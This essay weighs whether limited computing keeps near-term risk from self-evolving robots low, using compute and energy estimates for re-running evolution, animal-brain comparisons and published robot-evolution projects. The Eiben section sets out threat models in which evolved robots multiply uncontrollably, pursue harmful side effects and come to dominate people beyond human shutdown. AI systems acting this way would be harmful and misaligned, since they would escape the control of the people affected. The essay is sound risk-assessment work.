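# Does limited processing power keep the near-term risk from self-evolving robots low?

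## What self-evolving robots are and where processing power matters

A self-evolving robot is a robot, or a line of robots, whose body, control program or both change without a person designing each change. The changes come from repeated variation and selection, as in animal breeding, or from the robot's own experience after it starts work. Researchers have evolved simulated robots since the 1990s, and a few laboratories now evolve physical ones. Would faster or more plentiful computers bring dangerous robots of this kind closer, and by how much?

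Processing power is relevant because evolution is wasteful. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a process that favours the more successful forms but produces large numbers of failures, and every failure takes computing or material to produce. The number of failures a project has the resources for may set the pace of evolution, but that depends on where the project uses its computing, which is easiest to see by following one round of the process.

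### One round of evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that varies candidate designs, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. Suppose the aim is a small robot that walks as far as possible in ten seconds. Each candidate starts as a list of numbers, called its genetic description or genotype, that specifies how many legs it has, how long each segment is, where the motors sit, and how far and fast each motor swings. Some of these numbers set the body plan, the arrangement of the physical parts, and the rest set the controller, the program that drives those parts.

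A run might begin with 20 such lists, filled at random. Construction turns each list into a simulated body in a physics program or into a set of parts for somebody to print and assemble. Each candidate then gets one test, called a fitness evaluation, in which the robot runs its controller on the ground for ten seconds and the distance it covers is measured. Most of the first 20 will fall over. Selection keeps the best five, say, and discards the others. New lists come from the survivors in two ways. Mutation copies one parent and changes a few numbers at random, so that a 10-centimetre shin becomes 11. Recombination mixes two parents, taking perhaps the leg lengths from one and the motor timing from the other. Twenty new lists make the next generation, and the process repeats.

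Fifty generations of 20 candidates require 1,000 evaluations. If each evaluation is a ten-second walk simulated in real time, the run takes a little under three hours. The 20 walks within a generation are independent, so 20 processors can simulate them at the same time and finish the whole run in about eight minutes. The generations must run in order, because each needs the results of the one before. If each candidate is instead a physical robot that takes an hour to build and test, the same run takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break, and the speed of the computer hardly affects the total.

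Published systems follow this outline with more complex methods. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, evolved robot hands of no preset shape, with up to five appendages and 25 joints. Each genotype has 32 numbers, which a neural network translates into a body one part at a time. Their algorithm keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the possible genotypes, draws 32 candidates from it, and shifts it towards those that scored best, instead of picking parents. A body too cramped for its motors gets a fitness of −950 and is not evaluated further. Every other body must learn a controller from scratch, by trial and error in simulation, before it can be scored. Each of these evaluations therefore includes a full course of training, which probably uses most of the computing.

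### Three things that go by the name

Most work in the field evolves designs in simulation and builds only the best ones. *Real-World Robot Evolution* reports that the huge majority of publications deal with digital evolution. The GOLEM project of 2000, an early landmark, evolved bodies and controllers together on a computer and then built the result. Guo and colleagues built five of their robotic hands from 3D-printed plastic and off-the-shelf motors, at $370 to $579 each. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built walking robots from identical self-powered legs and ran them outdoors over gravel, sand and mud.

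The Live Science headline *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* oversells that last project. The computer chose among ways of bolting together at most five ready-made modules. It used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs already tested and uses its predictions to pick the next ones to try. The designs didn't breed in the strict sense, but the search did vary and select them without a person drawing each one. So this kind of self-evolution exists in 2026 and works, but it stops when building starts. People screw the parts together, and the finished robot has no role in designing its successor.

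Breeding physical robots is much rarer. Every generation is built and then scored on how the machines behave. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015), a "mother robot" assembled and tested its own designs. In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, offspring joined their parents in the same environment, and by 2019 the Autonomous Robot Evolution project had a facility that built robots automatically.

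Building the robots is the hard part. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no 3D printer could make a complete robot, including its processor, battery, sensors and motors. Their practical alternative was to print the passive parts and have robot arms add ready-made components from storage. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, which describes the Autonomous Robot Evolution equipment, notes that people who evolve real robots often evolve only the controller and keep the body fixed.

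This second kind exists as laboratory equipment. None of these projects produced a population that reproduces outside a workshop stocked by people. In 2005, a robot made of cube-shaped modules built a replica of itself, but the replica was identical to the original, so there was no variation for selection to act on. The walking robots built by Yu and colleagues cannot copy themselves or attach another leg without help.

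A deployed robot that updates its own program from experience acts, records what happened, and permanently changes its controller, without generations or offspring. Laboratories have demonstrated this on real hardware, but *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most humanoids still run programs that their makers trained beforehand and then froze.

A robot can adapt to change without evolving. Yu and colleagues trained one controller on recordings of a simulated robot that had lost various limbs. With that controller, a physical robot kept moving forward after amputations that had not occurred in training, even though its program did not change.

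Alarming scenarios usually seem to involve a single machine that learns on the job, designs itself a better body and builds it without help. None of the projects above is close to doing all three. Even *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of programs that rewrite their own code, treats evolving hardware as a longer-term goal.

### Where computing enters

The amounts of computing involved differ greatly and are measured in FLOP. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Computing speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s, just as the flow of water is measured in litres per minute.

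Search computing is the total computation used to find or train a design, usually in a data centre before the robot acts. Guo and colleagues ran eight Nvidia B300 chips for 16 hours to train the networks behind their 32-number genotype. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, an assumed round figure, the training took 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 57,600 seconds, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. This total excludes the computation used to evolve the hands.

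Part of that search is simulating the physical world, which poses its own difficulty because a simulation has to be accurate as well as fast. To train one candidate hand to rotate objects, Guo and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated copies of the task in parallel through 500 rounds of 32 time steps, or about 66 million steps in all. At the robot's 30 steps a second, a single physical hand would need 25 days of uninterrupted practice to gather as much experience. They also ran a trial of 70 generations in which every hand had to learn five tasks. By the same arithmetic, that trial would take up to 500 years of physical practice, or a little less if some candidates failed the early checks. They call evolution without simulation prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots.

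More computing plainly helps with that. It does less for accuracy. Roboticists call the loss of performance when a design from simulation runs on a physical robot the reality gap. The better of the two rotating hands that Guo and colleagues built turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation and at 1.39 on average in reality. (The physical tests used objects that were new to the robot, so some of the loss may come from the objects and not from faulty physics.)

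*RoboBuilder* (2026), a project in which AI agents design robots and people build them by hand, lists friction, flex, backlash (the play between moving parts) and weight distribution as things a simulated test can get wrong. When a built robot fails, the agent adjusts the simulator until the simulated robot fails the same way as the filmed one, and only then looks for a better design. This correction starts from film of a real robot, which a faster processor cannot replace.

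Onboard computing is the processing speed available inside the robot while it acts. Battery power, heat, weight and memory all limit it. Based on the published layer sizes, the controller of an evolved hand is a neural network with roughly half a million adjustable numbers. Each number is used in about one multiplication and one addition per decision, so a decision takes around a million FLOP, and 30 decisions a second take around 30 million FLOP/s. At that rate, the 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP of the eight-chip job would take nearly half a million years.

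Yu and colleagues likewise judge their walking controllers small enough, in principle, to run on the microcontroller inside a single leg. But these skills are modest. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their own tasks are cognitively simple and require no planning. A robot that had to interpret a scene and plan ahead would need much more processing power.

Because these jobs mostly run on different machines at different times, a shortage of computing for one is little evidence of a shortage for the others. Hardware headroom is the computing available beyond what a system needs, measured in factors of ten. A robot whose chip runs at 3 billion FLOP/s, with a controller that needs 30 million, has two factors of ten to spare. That surplus did not help find the controller, because the search ran in a data centre long before. Similarly, a thousandfold surplus in the data centre does not increase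 the capacity of the robot's battery. A radio link makes this separation somewhat less strict. Yu and colleagues ran their controllers on a remote computer over WiFi, but this added a delay that they had to imitate in training.

A binding constraint is the one shortage that limits the outcome, so easing any other shortage changes nothing. If each walking robot takes an hour to build in hardware, a second assembly line cuts the run from six weeks to three, but a computer ten times faster doesn't shorten it. In simulation, the faster computer cuts the run from eight minutes to less than one. The constraint can also change, since a team whose simulation takes almost no time may end up waiting for the printer. "Computers are too weak" can therefore mean too weak to search, to simulate faithfully, or to run inside a robot, and evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others.

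### What counts as soon, and as serious

"Near term" means the five years to the end of 2031. "Serious risk" means large-scale harm that people could not stop by switching off or confining the machines. A factory robot that learns a bad habit and injures someone does real harm, but it doesn't meet this definition because a colleague can cut the power. The dangers that Eiben and colleagues name (runaway multiplication, harmful adaptation and domination over people) would also have to meet this definition to count.

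There are three views on how processing power affects that risk. Some roboticists and AI researchers think computers are too weak for evolution or learning to produce anything formidable soon. Others reply that computers are already powerful enough, partly because, as Eiben and colleagues argue, a robot no smarter than an animal could do significant harm. The third view is that computing was never the main obstacle, and that the danger depends on whether people keep control over which machines get built and copied.

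## The view that limited processing power keeps serious risk distant

Luzius Brodbeck, who built the "mother robot" that assembled and tested its own designs, talked to a reporter in September 2015 about where such machines might lead. The full headline of the Science|Business article, *My smart robot is capable of evolving* (2015), also includes the claim that the robot "doesn't pose an existential risk". The headline is in quotation marks, as if Brodbeck had said it, but none of his quoted remarks contains the phrase. He says, more mildly, that he is not "personally worried robots will take over any time soon", and he thinks that people who see the work that goes into making a robot will realise how difficult it is and worry less.

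Brodbeck's robot glued together between one and five plastic cubes, differently each time, and took about a year and a half to build. He said a more sophisticated one would take serious effort, and that robots have a very long way to go before they are truly creative. Brodbeck, a working roboticist, thought the danger was far off because robots are hard to make. He mentions no shortage of processors, memory or speed, so it would be wrong to cite him for the view that computers are too weak.

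### Winfield's energy bill

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory makes the argument about computing in terms of energy. His short 2014 discussion paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, argues against the expectation that artificial evolution would carry AI past human intelligence. He contends that evolving complex machines would take a "colossal" amount of energy, well beyond what anyone could realistically supply in the near or medium term.

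Winfield's formula for the total energy is E = g × p × e, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. The most complex evolved controllers of the time had perhaps 100 artificial neurons, compared with 302 real ones in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Evolving one might take 1,000 generations of 100 candidates, which a workstation runs in ten hours using about 9,000 kilojoules (2.5 kilowatt-hours). A human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections between neurons, so Winfield guesses that each test of a comparable artificial creature could use 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> times more energy.

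That multiplication alone doesn't support Winfield's conclusion. With the same number of tests, the total is between 25 billion and 2.5 trillion kilowatt-hours, and even the upper figure is under 2 per cent of the primary energy humanity used in 2010. The rest of his case depends on further requirements that he cannot quantify. Complex creatures need longer tests. They would also have to evolve among other evolving species, because in nature complexity seems to come from organisms adapting to one another, and simulating a whole ecosystem could increase the energy needed by many more factors of ten. A thousand generations would presumably be far too few as well. These are reasonable points, but Winfield himself later called the colossal energy requirement a "hunch".

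Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. His upper bound is all the solar energy that living things have ever captured, about 5.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> exajoules (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules). For the lower bound, he counted only the food energy of our direct ancestors' populations and got about 8,000 exajoules, but the inputs in his table multiply out to about 800, so the printed figure looks ten times too high. With 800 as the lower bound, the range is from a year and a half to ten billion years of human energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 exajoules a year. Winfield thinks nobody can narrow this range, because nobody can say how much of the Earth's life was needed for humans to evolve.

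### What evolution had failed to produce

A record of actual failures would be better evidence than a forecast of the processing power required, and Roman Yampolskiy (2018) compiled such a record in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also writes about the dangers of AI. He reviewed the literature on genetic programming, which applies evolution to program code, and found no case in which it had produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. By "non-trivial" he means a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. "From scratch" means that the run doesn't start with an existing version of the program, although it may use existing code libraries.

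Yampolskiy's most memorable example is AI Programmer, a 2017 system that needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and even that program's code ended in random characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy admits that he picked an extreme case, but an earlier review he cites found a similar limit, with evolved programs containing at most two nested loops (one repeating block of code inside another). He concludes that the field's celebrated results all optimise something that people had already set up.

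He writes in his abstract that computational complexity prevents a solution "as currently attempted", and he calls insufficient computing a very likely explanation. The longest part of the paper compares computers with the biosphere, whose DNA might process 10<sup>22</sup> times as much as a leading supercomputer of the time. But in his conclusion he gives a different reason, that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, meaning there is no gradual path through it. A program with one wrong character usually fails outright, so its score doesn't show how close it was to working. By contrast, a robot with a leg one centimetre too short can still walk a little, and the algorithm can use its score to work out which changes would help.

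The two explanations are compatible if the search is blind. Each extra binary digit in a genetic description doubles the number of possible designs, so a computer a thousand times faster lets a blind search handle only about ten more digits. In that sense computers are too weak, and they would still be too weak after decades of improvement. The same amount of computing can achieve more when the score rewards partial success. Going from "hi" to "I love all humans" added 15 characters and took about a thousand times as many generations. That is slow, but a blind search would need at least 26 times as much work for each extra letter, which would have put the longer phrase permanently out of reach.

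Research on artificial life, which evolves simulated organisms, supports the same conclusion. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* reports that most such systems rather quickly reach a state in which nothing qualitatively new appears. It concludes from 60 years of work that variation, inheritance and differential reproduction are not enough by themselves to keep producing novelty. If a run stalls for that reason, a faster computer only makes it stall sooner.

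Yampolskiy thinks we are unlikely to evolve highly sophisticated AI agents that could threaten our safety, because evolving complex software seems impossible. He expects people to build general AI by other means first, and thinks they might then use it to guide evolution. His argument addresses only one route to dangerous machines. It also dates from 2018, before language models were used to guide the evolution of programs. However, that method starts from models trained on human code, so it would not pass his "from scratch" test.

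### The cost of repeating biological evolution

Evolution has already produced formidable creatures, so another way to judge whether computers are too weak is to ask how much computing it would take to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They were examining whether the evolution of human intelligence is a good reason to expect human-level AI, not arguing that robots are safe. One version of the argument from evolution requires computers fast enough to re-run the process.

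They start with the number of neurons alive at any time, because testing candidates is the part of evolution that takes the most computation, and testing a mind means running it. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, a generous estimate of 10<sup>5</sup>, insects have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup>.

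Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the simulation has to cover at most a billion years. To cover a billion years in one year, it must run 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than real time.

The last input is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which is highly uncertain. A very simple model takes about 1,000. A model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more, or roughly 10<sup>10</sup>. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could take 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the very simple model, or as few as about one per neuron per second.

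The upper estimate is 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s, from 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>10</sup> operations × 10<sup>9</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom print 10<sup>31</sup> as the lower estimate, but their stated inputs of 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1 operation × 10<sup>9</sup> give 10<sup>34</sup>, so the printed figure seems to be a thousand times too low. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

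The one-year deadline is arbitrary, and total computation is easier to compare with other projects. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the printed range corresponds to between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest estimate for a single training run published by the research organisation Epoch AI was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Repeating evolution would take roughly 12 to 25 factors of ten more than that, or 15 to 25 with the corrected lower end. Training runs have probably grown since. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, uses Epoch's data to put growth in computing at 3.6 times a year, which would narrow the gap by one factor of ten about every two years.

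The essay is about the best-known later use of this kind of calculation, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra treats computing as a key bottleneck. She used six biological comparisons to estimate how much computing such software would need, and the "evolution anchor" gave the largest estimate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out her arithmetic. About 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time, the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm (10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s), and this went on for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which gives a total of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. (The 2026 essay gives 10<sup>45</sup>, which doesn't match her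 inputs.) Cotra's figure is close to the corrected lower end of the 2012 range because both calculations have the world's animals performing about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second.

Critics have since revised Cotra's estimate both up and down. One objection is that Cotra counted the computation needed to simulate brains but not their environment. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take about 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ege Erdil instead calculated how much computation all the energy Earth has received from the Sun could power at the best efficiency physics allows, and got 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that ideal efficiency with the human body's and got 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. They also tried to estimate the computation needed for a simpler simulated environment, just rich enough for intelligence to evolve, but gave up after about 20 hours' work.

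| Estimate | Total FLOP | Factors of ten above 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 12 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end from their inputs | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 15 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 25 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> | 14 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, solar energy at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 14 |
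| Erdil, solar energy at the physical limit | 10<sup>45</sup> | 18 |
| Molecular simulation of the Earth | 10<sup>60</sup> | 33 |

Estimates of the computing power needed to repeat evolution differ widely, but even the lowest is hundreds of billions of times more than the largest training run on Epoch's list used. If building a dangerous robot required repeating evolution, nobody would do it by 2031.

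### Whether engineers would have to repeat it

Human-level AI almost certainly doesn't need as much computation as re-running natural evolution would, and most of the people who estimated that amount say so. Winfield concedes that human-level AI would not require such a re-run. Cotra treated her estimate as a soft upper bound, because she assumed that human engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection does, and she gave it a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast.

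Natural selection is a very inefficient way to produce intelligence, mainly because it doesn't select for intelligence specifically. Shulman and Bostrom list some of the waste. Much selection goes into arms races between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. In a dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit much from a better ability to learn. An engineer can avoid all of this, and can also stop a test once the result is clear instead of simulating a whole life. A machine that runs on electricity also doesn't need to evolve a metabolism.

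Shulman and Bostrom say that this could save 5 factors of ten, or 10, or 25, and that they have no good basis for choosing. The size of the saving matters more than anything else in the calculation. A saving of 5 would still leave a hopeless gap of 7 to 20 factors of ten, while a saving of 25 would close the gap even at the high end. They doubt that the savings are large enough, but it seems odd to rest much confidence about robots on such an uncertain number.

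Starting from existing designs probably reduces the computation needed even further, although it changes the task. Yampolskiy's examples of failure all come from runs that started from scratch, and he notes that people do use genetic programming to improve existing software. Robot makers also start from existing designs. Guo and colleagues gave their evolving hands ready-made motors and a fixed set of tasks, and the preparatory training took about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 20 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor. The hands are far less capable than an animal, so this figure doesn't show how much computation animal-like ability would require. But the amount of computation natural evolution took did not affect whether the project could succeed.

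The history of Cotra's forecast is another reason to be cautious about treating the evolution figure as protection. Her central estimate for transformative AI fell in the 2050s, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now judges implausibly late. The main error was in how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She had assumed that methods would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but they improved about threefold. Removing the extreme anchors, including the evolution anchor, barely changes the model's output. The improvements in methods came in training AI models and might not carry over to evolving robots, but they show how quickly an estimate of required computing can go out of date when methods are improving.

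Finally, there is the target. All the estimates above are about producing human-level intelligence, and a robot might do serious harm with much less. Take a brain the size of a fruit fly's, with 10<sup>5</sup> neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each. One simulated day of its life costs about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, so the computing in the largest run on Epoch's list would pay for nearly 60 trillion such days. That is a great many tests by the standards of evolutionary robotics, where a run may involve a few thousand. It is also about what the world's insects get through in half a second. A project with a good scoring method could do a lot with 60 trillion tests, whereas a blind one would be competing with the whole history of insects. (The sum leaves out the simulated body and its surroundings, which might cost more than the brain.)

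### The luck that evolution may have needed

The task may be harder than the table suggests, because the estimates cover only the evolution that happened on Earth and assume that a second attempt would also work. Humans could only ever find themselves on a planet where it had worked, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Everyone who looks back at their own history sees a success, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. If the second case is true, a faithful re-run of Earth's history would almost certainly fail, and the computation needed would have to include all the failed planets. Erdil allows up to a factor of a million for this effect, which Ahuja and Schmidt include in their survey, but in the extreme case the adjustment has no limit.

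Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of your kind. You then can't infer how hard it was for humans to evolve from the fact that they did, because observers would find the same thing whether it was easy or hard. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour theories on which more observers exist, since you exist yourself. That makes easy evolution more probable by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup> in this example. Many people find it suspicious that a rule of reasoning could settle a question about biology with almost no evidence.

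Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, intelligence in other lines of descent still counts as evidence, because the selection effect only guarantees that we find it in our own. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants did much the same after splitting from our line more recently. So the evolution of clever animals from ones with primitive nervous systems was probably not a freak event. The argument doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which seem to have evolved only once and may have required luck, or the step to human-level ability, which no other species has reached.

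The timing of human evolution provides a little more evidence. Suppose many people each have an hour to pick several locks by luck, and you hear only about those who succeed. If many of the locks were very hard, the successful people will typically have finished just before time ran out. The Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which is more than we would expect if intelligence had required many improbable steps. In one model that Shulman and Bostrom cite, if there had been seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. There were therefore probably few such steps, although even one could have been too improbable for any computer to reproduce. On balance, Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary record should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is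 feasible.

The selection effect is a serious objection to the idea that brute-force evolution could produce a human-level mind. It is a much weaker objection for robots with the abilities of a crow or an octopus, because the separate origins of those abilities count as real evidence, and it doesn't apply to robots whose designers supply the nervous system themselves.

### Where the limit applies

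The argument from processing power is strongest against a scenario in which someone starts a population of simple simulated creatures, leaves it running on a large computer, and ends up with something that can outwit people. With blind search and no head start, this would take more computing power than any plausible growth in hardware could provide in the near term. Building the creatures physically makes the problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom note that robot bodies interacting with the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate it, but they estimate that repeating the important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years, because bodies move in real time.

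But most worries about self-evolving robots don't depend on that scenario. A project can begin with a working body, a trained controller and a narrow goal, as Yu and colleagues did when they let a computer choose among arrangements of ready-made legs. The gap of 12 to 25 factors of ten applies to evolving a human mind from nothing, as nature did, and can't be used to estimate how far a working robot is from becoming dangerous.

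## The view that enough processing power already exists

Eiben and colleagues argued in 2021 that an evolving robot with a body and the intelligence of an animal could do significant damage. In their view, this makes evolving robots a different case from superintelligence, meaning a machine that outthinks people at almost everything. Many warnings about future AI concern superintelligence, which plenty of people find implausible or remote. Even weak and rather stupid robots might do serious harm in groups, since ants and wasps achieve together what none of them could alone. The number of robots and how well they cooperate may therefore matter more than how clever each one is.

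Eiben and colleagues describe three risks of robot evolution: multiplication, maladaptation and domination. Robots that reproduce quickly could use up the space, energy or raw materials in an area, much as a swarm of locusts can strip a region's crops and cause a famine, although a single locust is harmless. Maladaptation could occur because selection favours whatever does the assigned task best and ignores side effects, so robots might take houses apart for the stone, cut up car tyres for the rubber, or injure people who get in the way. Domination could emerge without anyone selecting for it. Robots that became cleverer, stronger or more emotionally stable than people might arrange human life as a parent arranges a child's, and people would lose some autonomy even if nobody got hurt.

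Domination by robots would presumably take much more than an animal's intelligence, so that scenario doesn't support the claim that modest computers are enough. The comparison with locusts supports it best, because a swarm can cause famine and has no single off switch. But locusts feed and breed without help, which no robot yet does.

Eiben and colleagues give no probability or date for any of these harms, though they did expect the first robots that reproduce and evolve more or less autonomously within a decade, so by about 2031. They concede that such worries may seem far-fetched now, but argue that people who wait for the problems to appear will probably be too late. They also don't estimate how much processing power an animal-level robot would need, so the argument that enough already exists has to rely on comparisons between computers and nervous systems.

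### Moravec's scale of animals and computers

People have been calling computers powerful enough for about fifty years, and for robots that have to see, the claim was at first plainly wrong. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed with his adviser John McCarthy about it in the early 1970s. As Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy held that existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second, which was far too slow even for the stereo vision Moravec was trying to run in real time. By 1980, according to Moravec (2000) in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a robot called the Stanford Cart could cross an obstacle course using stereo vision, but it took five hours to cover 30 metres.

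In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much more processing power robots needed by examining nervous tissue that does a job computers can also do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The human retina has about a million output fibres, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work is equivalent to 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much work per cubic centimetre, matching it takes 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

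Dividing that figure by 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. At that rate, an insect with 100,000 neurons comes to about 10<sup>8</sup> instructions a second. In 2000, Moravec wrote that the personal computers of 1999 matched insect nervous systems but fell short of a goldfish's brain.

He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". His estimate for the human brain had already risen from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> as he changed methods, and the last increase came from scaling up by volume instead of by number of neurons. The figure of 1,000 instructions is also too low to simulate a real neuron. It is based on efficient programs that imitate what a thousand or so neurons do together.

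Moravec expected robots to develop in much the same order as animals, but about ten million times faster. Evolution reached human intelligence through a long chain of creatures that could each survive, and he thought engineers could reach it through a chain of robots that were each commercially viable, without any major new theory. He expected computers to do more and more of the design work. He described four generations of general-purpose robot.

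| Generation | Comparable animal | Instructions per second | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | Almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Second | Mouse | 10<sup>11</sup> | Improve slowly, using signals for good and bad outcomes |
| Third | Monkey | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Learn quickly by rehearsing actions in a simulation |
| Fourth | Human | 10<sup>14</sup> | Generalise and reason abstractly |

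He thought the first generation might arrive by 2010. It didn't, although the hardware exceeded his forecast. In the mid-1980s he had predicted that a $10,000 computer could perform 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second by 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists a chip at roughly that price that performed about 10<sup>14</sup>.

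Computers beat the forecast and robots missed it, as you would expect if something other than computing was scarce. But Moravec himself believed that computing sets the pace of progress towards intelligent machines, and he had some evidence. Between about 1990 and 2000, the computers available for robot research went from 1 MIPS to 1,000, and robots began to map office corridors and drive long distances, which had been hopeless before. Anyone who uses his scale to show that computers are now powerful enough should also explain why robots then fell behind computers.

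### Later estimates and simulated flies

In his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the method Carlsmith trusts most starts by counting the brain's signals. The human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Recordings and the brain's limited energy supply suggest that each synapse handles an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. In the simplest model, each signal adds a number to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Allowing for learning and more complicated neurons, Carlsmith finds 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

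He means that the processing power would be enough with the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He also doesn't claim to have found the minimum needed. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows that this many can make a bridge, but a better builder might use fewer.

Neuroscientists haven't agreed on a figure, partly because they disagree about how much detail matters. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s for simulating the brain's molecules. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his 10<sup>15</sup>, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> and treats anything from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> as reasonable.

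Insects are easier, because researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a simplified version of that brain, with 140,000 neurons, on 12 Intel chips designed to imitate nerve cells. They stimulated about 20 simulated neurons that respond to sugar, which activated a few hundred others, and compared this activity with the results from conventional simulators. They note that the fly's brain has fewer neurons and synapses than many commercial artificial neural networks.

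About a year later, Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, simulated the fly's whole central nervous system on one low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The network has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In 2,000 tests, the chip took an average of 0.087 seconds to simulate 0.1 seconds of activity, so it kept up with real time. It fell slightly behind on 5 of 28 artificial test patterns, where heavy visual input made too many neurons fire.

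Ye's main difficulty was fitting the state of every neuron into the small, fast memory on the chip, which he managed only by compressing each state from 41 bits to 24. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale. A single graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, but memory and the connections between chips limit simulations of mammal brains before raw processing power does. Judging a robot by processor speed alone can therefore make it seem closer to matching a mouse's brain than it is.

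### A fly and a bee on one robot computer

*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates the processing power needed to emulate an insect brain. The estimate assumes 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron, 10 signals per second at each synapse, and one operation per signal. Emulating a fruit fly brain with 100,000 neurons would then take 100,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, and a honeybee brain, with about a million neurons, would take 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

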